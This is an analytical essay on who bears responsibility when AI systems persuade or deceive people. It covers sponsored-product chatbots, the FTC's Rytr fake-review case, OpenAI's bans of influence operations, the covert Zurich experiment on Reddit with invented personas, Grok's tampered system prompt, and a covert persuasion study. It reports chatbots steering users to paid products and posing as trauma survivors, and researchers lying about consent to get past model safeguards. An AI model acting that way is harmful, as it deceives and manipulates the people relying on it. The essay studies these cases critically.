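Customers can reduce this favouritism by changing what they ask for. Maier and colleagues ran the flight test on ten downloadable models and two from OpenAI, then added a sentence to the customer's message asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Recommendations of the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the downloadable models and from 53.0% to zero for OpenAI's. The deployer's instructions had less effect. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer reduced its rate from 45% to 26%.

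The table probably accounts for only part of the improvement, since the sentence also included an instruction to choose on price. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 2.4% for the downloadable models. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser, without saying what to look for, left the rate at 20.1%. The remedy therefore suits purchases where the customer can state a simple rule, such as the lowest price, which is not possible when looking for a good novel.

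Customers also have to know that they should ask, and in the bookshop most of them suspected nothing. It would be odd to blame a traveller for leaving out a sentence she had no reason to think she needed. The result bears more on the deployer's responsibility, since the deployer could show every customer a neutral table before recommending anything.

In a much more serious case, Wu and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, and had a customer in financial trouble ask for help. GPT-5.1 recommended a lender 71% of the time. In the replication, OpenAI's two older models did so in all 200 trials and the downloadable models in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted any reply that mentioned such a lender or loan, which could include a warning against one, but they judged this to be rare. They did not try the table request here. They argue that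 a desperate customer is in no position to compare offers, so the developer's safety training is the only available control.

The company that deploys the chatbot is responsible because it can turn down the lender's money. If it accepts the money and tells the chatbot to promote the loans, it has made the most important decision before any customer arrives. The lender, as the client, is also responsible if it knows what kind of conversations the chatbot will promote its loans in.

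### What a label leaves undone

In the bookshop, the warning and the tags mostly failed to help people resist the chatbot's persuasion. They lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. That drop is about a sixth of the increase that persuasion produced over the 26.8% who chose a sponsored book when the chatbot described every book neutrally. A deployer might still argue that it has met its responsibility by labelling its promotions, and that customers who buy anyway have made up their own minds. The persuasion knowledge model gives this argument some support, since it predicts that people who recognise a sales pitch can defend themselves against it, but the bookshop result counts against it.

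The estimate is rough, and the true reduction could be about a third. The comparison is also less reliable than the others because the labelled version ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. But most of the effect remained under any interpretation of the results.

Some customers no doubt saw the sponsorship tag and sensibly decided that a sponsored book can still be a good one. Many others don't seem to have connected the tag with the chatbot's behaviour, since customers named the promoted books with only 35.1% accuracy even though the shop had labelled them. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the tag without recognising the chatbot's advice as a sales pitch. The models occasionally added to the problem by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

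Another problem was that the tags appeared only on the sponsored books. The tactics most closely linked to a sale were the caveats and flat descriptions that the models gave the unsponsored books, where customers saw no warning.

Labelling a product as sponsored meets the obligation to disclose payment, but it does not excuse what the chatbot says about the other products. A camera salesman who admits that he earns a commission on one model still wrongs his customer if he invents reasons to doubt the others. The labels did not change how the models described the books, because the deployer's instruction to persuade was still in place. Salvi and colleagues propose going further by separating recommendations from commercial aims, having outsiders audit system prompts, or restricting the tactics that a shopping assistant may use.

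### Why a warning worked better in politics

A warning did much better in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Those who read a warning changed their views about half as much as those who did not (a reduction of 48.1%, with a margin of error of about 11 points). The warning did not significantly lower their trust in AI in general.

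The bookshop warned customers that the chatbot would promote certain products and marked which ones, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning explained how a model persuades. Their description of selective, one-sided information would closely fit the way the chatbot treated the unsponsored books. In their second experiment, some participants also learned which way the model would argue, and this made no detectable difference. Explaining how a model persuades may therefore protect people more than telling them what it will promote.

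The situations also differed. Most of the political participants already had an opinion, and the model argued against it, so anyone who grew suspicious could keep their original view. A book buyer usually has no favourite and has to choose something. In this experiment, participants also depended on the chatbot for information, because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Even a wary customer may find it hard to discount advice when she has no other basis for choosing.

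These experiments cannot separate the two explanations, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently outside politics. Showing their paragraph to book buyers would test this. If it halved the effect there too, about 44% of customers would still choose a sponsored book, compared with about 27% when the chatbot described every book neutrally. The deployer can get the lower figure without a warning by deleting the instruction to persuade.

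## Rytr and the sale of software that writes reviews for clients

In the bookshop, the same party instructed the chatbot and ran the shop. Other companies sell writing that their clients publish. Rytr sold subscribers a tool that wrote customer reviews. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned it from selling any such tool, then lifted the ban a year later. Rytr was the deployer, its subscribers were the clients, and shoppers who relied on the reviews were the recipients.

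### A few words in, a finished review out

Rytr offered 43 kinds of writing, including emails, blog posts and story plots. The FTC's *Complaint*, published in September 2024, concerned "Testimonial & Review", which Rytr had introduced in April 2021. The user picked a language, a tone such as "convincing" or "critical", and a level of creativity, then typed a few keywords. Rytr generated up to three reviews for the user to copy. Unlimited text of every kind cost $29 a month.

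In one session, a user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool wrote a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner who found the shampoo easy to use and whose dog smelled better than ever, shed less and had a shinier coat. In another session, the user typed "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection". The review began "I am a roofer by trade" and described the writer as the company's customer for more than two years.

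Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One subscriber produced over 83,000 about moving companies. Another produced over 39,200 about "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone, or more than 1,200 a day. A subscriber who had signed up with a business email address generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

### Two ways to hold a supplier liable

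Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Rytr itself had not told shoppers anything, so the three commissioners who voted for the complaint needed a legal theory under which a supplier of the software could be liable.

The Federal Trade Commission accused Rytr of providing the *means and instrumentalities* of deception. Under this doctrine, a company that equips others to mislead the public breaks the law itself, even if it never deals with the public. The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, a clothing company whose labels falsely claimed that its clothes were made of wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought the clothes knew the labels were false. The court held it liable anyway, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

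The commissioners also accused Rytr of an *unfair* practice, a charge that does not require a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The commissioners argued that fake reviews lead shoppers to waste money and take sales from honest businesses, and that shoppers could not tell Rytr's reviews from real ones. They saw no offsetting benefit because, in their view, the tool had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use" and its likely only use was to help subscribers post fake reviews.

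Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's commissioners approved the *Decision and Order* by three votes to two on 16 December 2024. It banned Rytr for 20 years from selling or promoting any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. The order imposed no fine, and Rytr had already withdrawn the tool. Rytr could still sell a general writing assistant that would produce a review if a user asked for one.

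### Pencils, video recorders and a missing victim

Two commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the majority's theory would condemn anyone who sells pencils, paper or word processors, since customers can use these to write fake reviews. He compared the tool to the Betamax video recorder. People could use the recorder to copy television programmes illegally, but the Supreme Court refused to hold its maker liable because it also had substantial lawful uses. He added that punishing a company for a product that helps people write threatens free speech.

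Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, stressed that the majority had no evidence that anyone had posted a review from the tool. She said the majority had treated drafts as finished reviews, though users chose the tone and could edit the text. She asked why Rytr would offer up to three versions to compare if it expected people to post them blindly.

Neither dissenter thought that suppliers should always escape liability. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use. He also accepted that a supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use it to deceive people. He therefore disagreed with the majority largely about what legitimate uses the tool had and what Rytr knew.

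### Why the FTC lifted the ban

On December 22, 2025, Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador, the only other remaining voter, set the order aside. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which courts and the agency have held suppliers liable for providing the means of deception. Ferguson's dissent gives the details of the older cases.

| When a supplier is liable | Earlier example | Why the FTC decided in 2025 that Rytr did not qualify |
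|---|---|---|
| It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers | A supplier gave retailers misleading list prices | Rytr had not created such material, though its customers might have |
| Its product is inherently deceptive | Manufacturers made punchboards for shops to run illegal lotteries | The tool could write an honest first draft |
| It knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to break the law | A clockmaker licensed its famous name to a firm that it knew was deceiving buyers | The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any deceptive use |

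The answer on the marketing material is too quick, because the 2024 majority did allege that Rytr had "created false and deceptive written content". The comparison with pencils fails here because Rytr's tool made up content itself, including the shinier coat. Holyoak's argument that a draft is not a statement by Rytr to anybody is a better reply. Whether "I am a roofer by trade" is true depends on who posts it, whereas Winsted Hosiery's labels were false whichever shop sold the clothes. The same point distinguishes Rytr from Air Canada, whose chatbot made statements to customers in the airline's name.

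In discussing whether the tool was inherently deceptive, Ferguson and Meador wrote in the 2025 order that the complaint itself acknowledged the tool's usefulness for editable first drafts. The majority never conceded this. The cited paragraph describes only how quickly and easily the tool produced genuine-sounding reviews, which was part of the accusation. But the majority had not shown that honest use was negligible. It counted 630 subscribers who had each generated more than 100 reviews and did not say how many had generated one or two.

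The majority hardly used its best evidence, which concerned Rytr's knowledge. Nobody needs 1,200 honest reviews of replica handbags and watches a day, and Rytr had the figures in its own records. A court could reasonably have found that Rytr had reason to know what that subscriber was doing, much as general information was enough to put Nahimana on notice. But the majority never alleged that anyone at Rytr had looked at the figures, or that the company had kept serving the subscriber despite them. A narrower complaint about Rytr's heaviest users would have come much closer to meeting Ferguson's own test. It could also have led to a requirement to investigate such accounts rather than a ban on the tool.

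Ferguson and Meador rejected the unfairness theory because the majority had not shown that injury was likely or that the harm outweighed the benefits. The missing published review matters less here than they suggest, because the law requires only that injury be likely. Anyone who generated 83,000 reviews of moving companies probably meant to publish some of them. The weak part of the majority's case was that it dismissed the benefits without evidence.

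The FTC also gave a reason unrelated to the meaning of Section 5. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". This explains why the FTC returned to Rytr, but it adds little to the argument. Ferguson and Meador named no product the ban had delayed or company it had deterred. They reasoned that the ban was an undue burden because Rytr had broken no law, so the policy argument depends on the legal one. The legal objections also predate the plan, since both dissents date from September 2024.

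No court tested either position. Holyoak had warned that settlements let the FTC advance theories that a court would probably reject. The reversal had a similar weakness, because Rytr agreed to it and nobody had to argue for keeping the ban.

### The same draft in two people's hands

The dog shampoo review is a good test of both sides' claims about the tool. Suppose it goes to Tom, an honest customer who has used the shampoo on his dog but typed in nothing about either. The draft can match his experience only by chance, so he has to check every detail. Holyoak used this example to show that Tom might benefit. When he reads that the dog sheds less, he may remember that it has actually been shedding more, and say so. Other shoppers then learn something he would otherwise have left out.

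If the seller of the shampoo receives the same draft and wants to post it as a customer's review, he has nothing to check. He needs the invented details that Tom must correct, because they make the review sound as if its writer has washed a dog. Truth in Advertising (2024), an American consumer group, noted in its comments to the FTC that subscribers did not have to enter anything about their experience of a product.

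The tool has honest uses, so "likely only use" was too strong. A claim about its purpose also can't rest on volume alone, since the heavy users were a minority of unknown size. But Rytr's design helped the dishonest seller far more than it helped Tom. The company could have asked users what they had bought and what they liked or disliked about it, and told the model to write only from the answers. Tom would have kept nearly all of the benefit. The seller could still have lied, but he would have had to make up each experience himself, which is slow for anyone who wants thousands. A monthly limit on reviews would not have affected Tom.

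A supplier that could take such simple precautions and does not is at fault in a way that a pencil maker is not, whether or not Section 5 applies to it. But the ban was a poor remedy, because Rytr's dishonest subscribers could have moved to another tool. Any general chatbot can write a fake review on request, and the order deliberately covered only services dedicated to reviews or promoted for writing them.

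### What the client still answers for

Fake reviews remained illegal after the ban was lifted. In August 2024, a month before they split over Rytr, the commissioners had voted five to nothing for a rule against such reviews. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) prohibits selling or buying fake reviews and restricts reviews by company insiders who do not disclose their connection. Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum* notes that the rule covers reviews generated by AI. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated the same day as the order that lifted Rytr's ban, reminds recipients that the agency can seek civil penalties from businesses that break the rule.

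The client usually knows what the supplier does not. If the seller of Dana's water filter generates fifty reviews and posts them under invented names, it knows that no such customers exist. It cannot blame the model for making up the details, because the seller chose to present them as real people's experiences. The same would be true of the subscriber who generated thousands of reviews for its own business, if it published them.

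The rule is more lenient where a business could not be expected to know that a review is fake. BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Reviews, Testimonials* (2024), a law firm's guide, describes exceptions for businesses that send many customers a general request for reviews and for platforms that only host reviews. So if the filter seller emailed all its buyers and one replied with an invented review, the seller would not normally be responsible for it.

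It is less clear whether the rule applies to a company like Rytr. Selling a subscription to a tool that produces fake reviews might count as selling the reviews, but neither FTC order addressed this. Both concerned Section 5, and Rytr had withdrawn the tool before the rule took effect in October 2024.

Clients can be held responsible only if somebody can find them. A person with 83,000 reviews can post them under thousands of names, and a shopper who reads one cannot tell where it came from. Consumer Reports (2024), another American consumer group, told the FTC that fake reviews persist because rule-breakers, including platforms that tolerate the abuse, face too few consequences. The supplier has a record of which client generated which reviews, which is a good reason to give it some duty to act, even when the client deserves most of the blame.

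### What a supplier owes once it can see misuse

Ferguson's test implies that once a supplier has reason to know that a client is using its product to deceive people, it must at least stop supplying that client or risk liability for the deception. OpenAI has gone further by looking for covert political campaigns and publishing what it finds.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, concerns two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. One group came from Russia and ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The other group came from Iran and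 used seven invented journalists to offer news outlets articles about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of these articles.

OpenAI rates the reach of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and most score 1 or 2. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5, its highest rating so far, and the Iranian articles a 4. The Iranian operators' social media comments got only a 2. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had put an operation that the company banned in August at the lower end of 3.

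The 5 reflects a hoax in Peru. The Russian operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish member of the European Parliament responded publicly after a Polish news report about one such event, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Peruvian outlet confirmed that the event took place, but OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for things they had not done.

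The scale measures how far a message travelled, not whether anyone believed it. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question, as the effect of wartime propaganda long was. The ratings also do not measure what ChatGPT contributed. The Russians used it mostly to write progress reports for their superiors, and only a minority of their work with it involved fakes. The Iranians' articles scored lower, but ChatGPT contributed more to them. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that it helped the Iranians write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. OpenAI instead emphasised that both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, a judgement that is also in the company's interest.

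The duty to stop applies even when the contribution is small. If OpenAI had read the progress reports ChatGPT wrote and kept the accounts open, it would have been knowingly helping to run a deceptive campaign, even if ChatGPT wrote nothing else. The size of the contribution matters more in deciding how much of the resulting harm OpenAI should answer for.

Finding misuse is harder for OpenAI than it would have been for Rytr. Rytr could have found its most suspicious subscribers by counting the reviews they generated. A progress report looks like ordinary office work until someone reads it, and routinely reading customers' conversations intrudes on the many who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI was also lucky that the Russian operators described their own scheme to it, since a more careful group would give away less. The earliest Iranian article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025, more than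 a year before the company announced the ban.

Bans also have limited effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people behind a likely Russian operation who returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. A ban therefore does more good if the supplier tells others what it found. OpenAI gave information on both October campaigns to the authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse, and that it shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Both companies choose what to publish, and outsiders can't count the operations they missed.

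People who have already read the false material also need to be told that it is false. OpenAI's report did not name the outlets that published the Iranian articles, though the company may have contacted them privately. Journalists identified two of them. Middle East Monitor took down the invented authors' pages, but posts by another fake journalist stayed up in the community section of the American site Daily Kos. If Rytr had closed the account with 83,000 reviews, it would have prevented the next batch, but any reviews already online would have kept misleading people until someone told the sites that hosted them.

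## Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich ran a covert influence campaign to find out how persuasive language models are outside the laboratory. The team's accounts posed as ordinary members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum with about 3.8 million members, and posted arguments written by language models. The researchers were the deployer and the forum's members were the recipients. Neither the members nor the volunteer moderators knew about the campaign.

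### How the experiment worked

Members of r/ChangeMyView post opinions they want challenged, for example that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. Anyone who replies directly to a post must dispute some part of it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards its writer a "delta". The forum does not allow bots or undisclosed AI-generated content, as Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post.

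The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft they later withdrew and never published. Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the *generic* condition, the models received only the post. In the *personalised* condition, another model first estimated the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the *community-aligned* condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

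The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. Another model judged them in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner, usually about 15 minutes later. The researchers said that one of them read every comment before it was posted.

The instructions to the profiling model included the lie that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data" (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) describes this as a way around the models' safety restrictions. If this is right, most of the responsibility for the profiling lies with the researchers and little with the models' developers, because a model cannot check whether people have consented.

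### What the withdrawn draft reported

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts. They discarded the posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Models, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Model, community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

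By this measure, the personalised comments did better than 99% of regular human commenters. But the loss of more than half the posts is a serious problem, because the rates for the models are too high if members whose views had not changed were more likely to delete their posts. Alpert and Adams add that the researchers did not control for bots or trolls, so the models may sometimes have been persuading other models. A delta also shows only what someone was willing to say in public at the time. The researchers did not report asking anyone later whether the new opinion had lasted, and in the British dialogue experiments most of the effect had faded within months.

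The comparison between the three conditions is more reliable, because the researchers assigned posts to them at random. Personalised comments did not do significantly better than generic ones, so the profiling, the most intrusive part of the study, had no detectable benefit. This fits the small effect of personalisation in the British experiments. The fine-tuned model did about half as well as the others, but this comparison is harder to interpret because the other two conditions also used models from Anthropic and Meta.

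The draft also stated that members never raised the concern that AI had written the comments, and cited this as a sign that such accounts could blend into online communities. But Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator, said in Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment* that he had recognised one of the accounts as a bot and suspected a foreign government was behind it, but had not reported it. Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Alpert and Adams, although the timing is unclear. The absence of complaints in the discussions was therefore weak evidence that the accounts had gone undetected.

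### Invented lives

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quoted three of the AI accounts. One presented itself as a male survivor of statutory rape, another wrote "as a Black man" and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, measured how common such claims were in 1,532 comments that the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. The Decoder reported a total of 1,783 comments in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. In 42.9% of the comments analysed, the account adopted an identity, such as an immigrant or a lawyer, and in 64.7% it claimed authority from personal experience. The second figure can be higher because an account can claim experience ("I've seen this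 happen") without adopting an identity. Only 3.9% of the comments cited formal credentials.

Jaidka and Ahmed compared the AI accounts' comments with findings from earlier studies of human comments on the same forum. Most of the human comments claimed no authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. The AI accounts cited outside sources in 74.8% of their comments. They also expressed disagreement in 93.3%, whereas people agreed and disagreed about equally often. The human comments came from other discussions, so differences in topic could explain part of the gap.

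Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 46.1% of the comments targeted the other person's identity, but they counted some that merely mentioned a group, including one about teenagers who seek out mental health diagnoses. The released comments are not labeled by experimental condition, so the figure cannot be used to tell how often the models used what the researchers had inferred about a member. Another language model did all the coding, and Jaidka and Ahmed checked its identity labels on only 100 comments, though they found no systematic errors.

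The figures for invented identities and experience need less interpretation, because a claim like "I work at a domestic violence shelter" is always false when a language model writes it. Even if the coding was wrong by ten percentage points, hundreds of the comments contained a false claim about the writer's life.

### The researchers' defence

The researchers admitted to the moderators that they had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, and apologised. But they argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so, and that the forum was an ethical place for such a test because its members ask for arguments against their own views. They also said they had checked each comment to make sure it was not harmful, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

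The human review makes the researchers' position worse. When a model invents a deadline for Dana's water filter, possibly nobody at any company knows that it is false. Here a researcher read the story about statutory rape, knew that no such man existed, and approved it for publication, so there is no responsibility gap. The researchers also seem to have had a narrow idea of harm. They maintained that none of the comments supported harmful positions, but The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that in some of them the AI argued there was merit in the theory that the September 11 attacks were a "controlled demolition".

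The researchers' best argument was that "an unaware setting was necessary" for realism, since the targets of a real influence campaign do not know about it either. Paid participants who know they are in a study may well behave differently.

Still, researchers can hide a good deal from people who have agreed to take part. In the 2026 experiments in which AI beat elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues obtained participants' consent but did not tell them whether their partner was a human or a model. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) came closer to real conditions. Its participants agreed at the start to a long study in which they might encounter persuasive information, and, as the title indicates, covert persuasion had little effect on their political views. Neither design fully reproduces a forum where nobody expects an experiment, but the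 second is close enough to make the word "necessary" hard to defend. Its result is also a reason to doubt that the delta figures reflect lasting changes of opinion.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving any unwitting members. The philosopher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic that the draft's general finding matched earlier laboratory results. If so, the experiment added too little knowledge to support the researchers' defence.

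### When researchers may skip consent

Research ethics sometimes allows studies without advance consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, set out the usual conditions for such studies. The risk should be no greater than people face in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be valuable enough to justify the study's downsides. The researchers must also tell people as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. In a community with its own authorities, such as a school, researchers also need permission from those authorities, and Hurst thinks the forum's moderators should have had this role.

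By these standards, *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) is much easier to justify, although it also took place on Reddit without consent. Its accounts gave awards to people's posts, and some posed as human. The paper acknowledges that this was a mild deception, but being misled about who gave an award is a minor matter. Hurst thought that the invented trauma counsellor would probably have kept the Zurich study from qualifying as low-risk research. She added that, on an ethics committee, she might not have foreseen the AI playing such roles, but the Zurich researchers were reading the comments and could see the roles it played.

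### Who could have stopped it

A university ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling the members or following the rules. Their draft nevertheless said that the committee had approved the study. According to Alpert and Adams, the researchers originally planned to use arguments based on values and never sought approval to switch to personal profiling.

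The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university replied that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal, though the moderators say that the principal investigator received a formal warning. The moderators told the subreddit's members about the experiment on 26 April.

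Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", announced formal legal demands and said Reddit had banned all the accounts. Within days the researchers gave up their plan to publish. They later offered a "full and deeply felt apology", according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would consult online communities before future experiments.

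The university also said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were therefore responsible. This is hard to reconcile with the warning it issued. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she did not yet know whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

The researchers are the most responsible, since they designed the experiment, knew the rules and approved the comments. The university's position partly resembles Barayagwiza's after April 1994, since it could have known of the danger but may have lost control of the people involved. However, it had reviewed the plan while the lead researcher still worked there, under a system in which its committee could not reject the plan. MacGregor believes that the researchers meant well and blames that system. Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's usage policies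 also required disclosure when people were dealing with an automated system, but such a rule does little unless the developer can detect violations.

### A complaint that does not depend on being persuaded

Even in the most successful condition, about 82% of the comments earned no delta. Members who received these comments suffered little or no outcome harm, but they could still complain of a process harm. The researchers had enrolled them in an experiment without asking and profiled some of them from their earlier posts and comments. The researchers had also let members give time and sympathy to invented people, so a member who replied kindly to the supposed rape survivor had reason to feel used even if he kept his original opinion.

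A member who doubted that men often keep quiet about sexual abuse might have changed his mind after reading the survivor's story. His new belief may well be true, but he would have reached it by luck, because the story was invented. The forum's rules require direct replies to oppose the post, so the models generated arguments against whatever a member believed. A member who started with a true belief would have met equally confident arguments against it, and perhaps an equally moving life story.

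One Retraction Watch reader objected that it should not matter who wrote the words if the words had the effect. This is a fair point for some comments. A member can judge the argument that unequal pay breeds resentment among teachers without knowing anything about its author, and if the accounts had posted only arguments like that, the complaint would be mainly about consent and the broken rule. But a comment that relies on personal experience, such as a survivor's, gives readers no evidence if the writer never had that experience.

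The experiment also wronged people who read none of the comments. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research includes among them the marginalised groups that the accounts impersonated and the wider research community, which depends on public trust. Forum members may now doubt a real survivor who tells his story there. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if its members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. This damage to trust is an outcome harm even if the comments changed nobody's mind.

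### The risks of an anonymous forum

The same reader argued that everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym anyway, and that members must know strangers lie. MacGregor acknowledges that bots invade the forum daily. On this view, anyone who joins such a forum accepts the risk of being deceived.

Expecting people to break a rule is different from agreeing to let them. The members also had more reason than most internet users to expect a human reply, because they had chosen a forum that bans undisclosed AI and whose volunteers spend hours removing it. A pseudonym conceals a person's name, often so that they can speak honestly about something painful, but readers have no reason to infer from it that the person's experiences are made up.

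Anonymity matters more when someone acts on what they read. One account posed as a person who had received poor care in a foreign hospital, according to a list from the moderators that 9to5Mac published. Suppose a member had cancelled an operation abroad because of that comment and lost the deposit. A tribunal applying the test from Moffatt's case would ask whether relying on an unverified stranger was reasonable, and the member might well lose the case. The member could still object that the researchers had deceived them about the patient, and so could someone who read the comment and kept their appointment.

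## A chatbot that argues politics without saying so

The Zurich researchers hid that a machine was writing, but even when users know they are talking to a chatbot, the company running it can hide what it has told the chatbot to argue. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then brought up attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). SpaceDaily reported that Grok told one user it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the subject. Musk had earlier accused South African leaders of promoting such a genocide.

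xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation early that morning, in breach of its policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the change had circumvented its review process. xAI promised extra checks on employees' changes, round-the-clock monitoring and the publication of Grok's system prompts. The Decoder (2025) points out that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

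If xAI's account is right, whoever made the change deserves most of the blame for what Grok wrote. But xAI both developed and deployed Grok, and it alone controlled the system prompt. After February, it also had reason to know that its checks could fail.

Users noticed the claims at once because they had nothing to do with baseball. A company trying to change political views would presumably be more careful. Until recently, nobody had measured how much a careful attempt could change people's views.

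### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested such a chatbot between August and September 2026. They built it with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. Participants first used it for four weeks, partly on paid tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it.

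The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view of *universal basic income*, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everybody. A control group and a third group both had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, the third group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view, while the other two groups chatted about autumn.

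The topic gave the chatbot a good chance of success. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, politicians of both parties have supported similar ideas, and the subject fits naturally into conversations about work or money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the idea. A non-profit chaired by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has studied basic income as a response to job losses from AI.

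Under the covert system prompt, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences for or against basic income when a conversation already touched on jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this at most once per conversation, and it was not to raise the subject if no opening came up.

### Waiting for someone to mention money

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. People mostly asked the chatbot about other things. Even the promising subjects were uncommon, with economic problems coming up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

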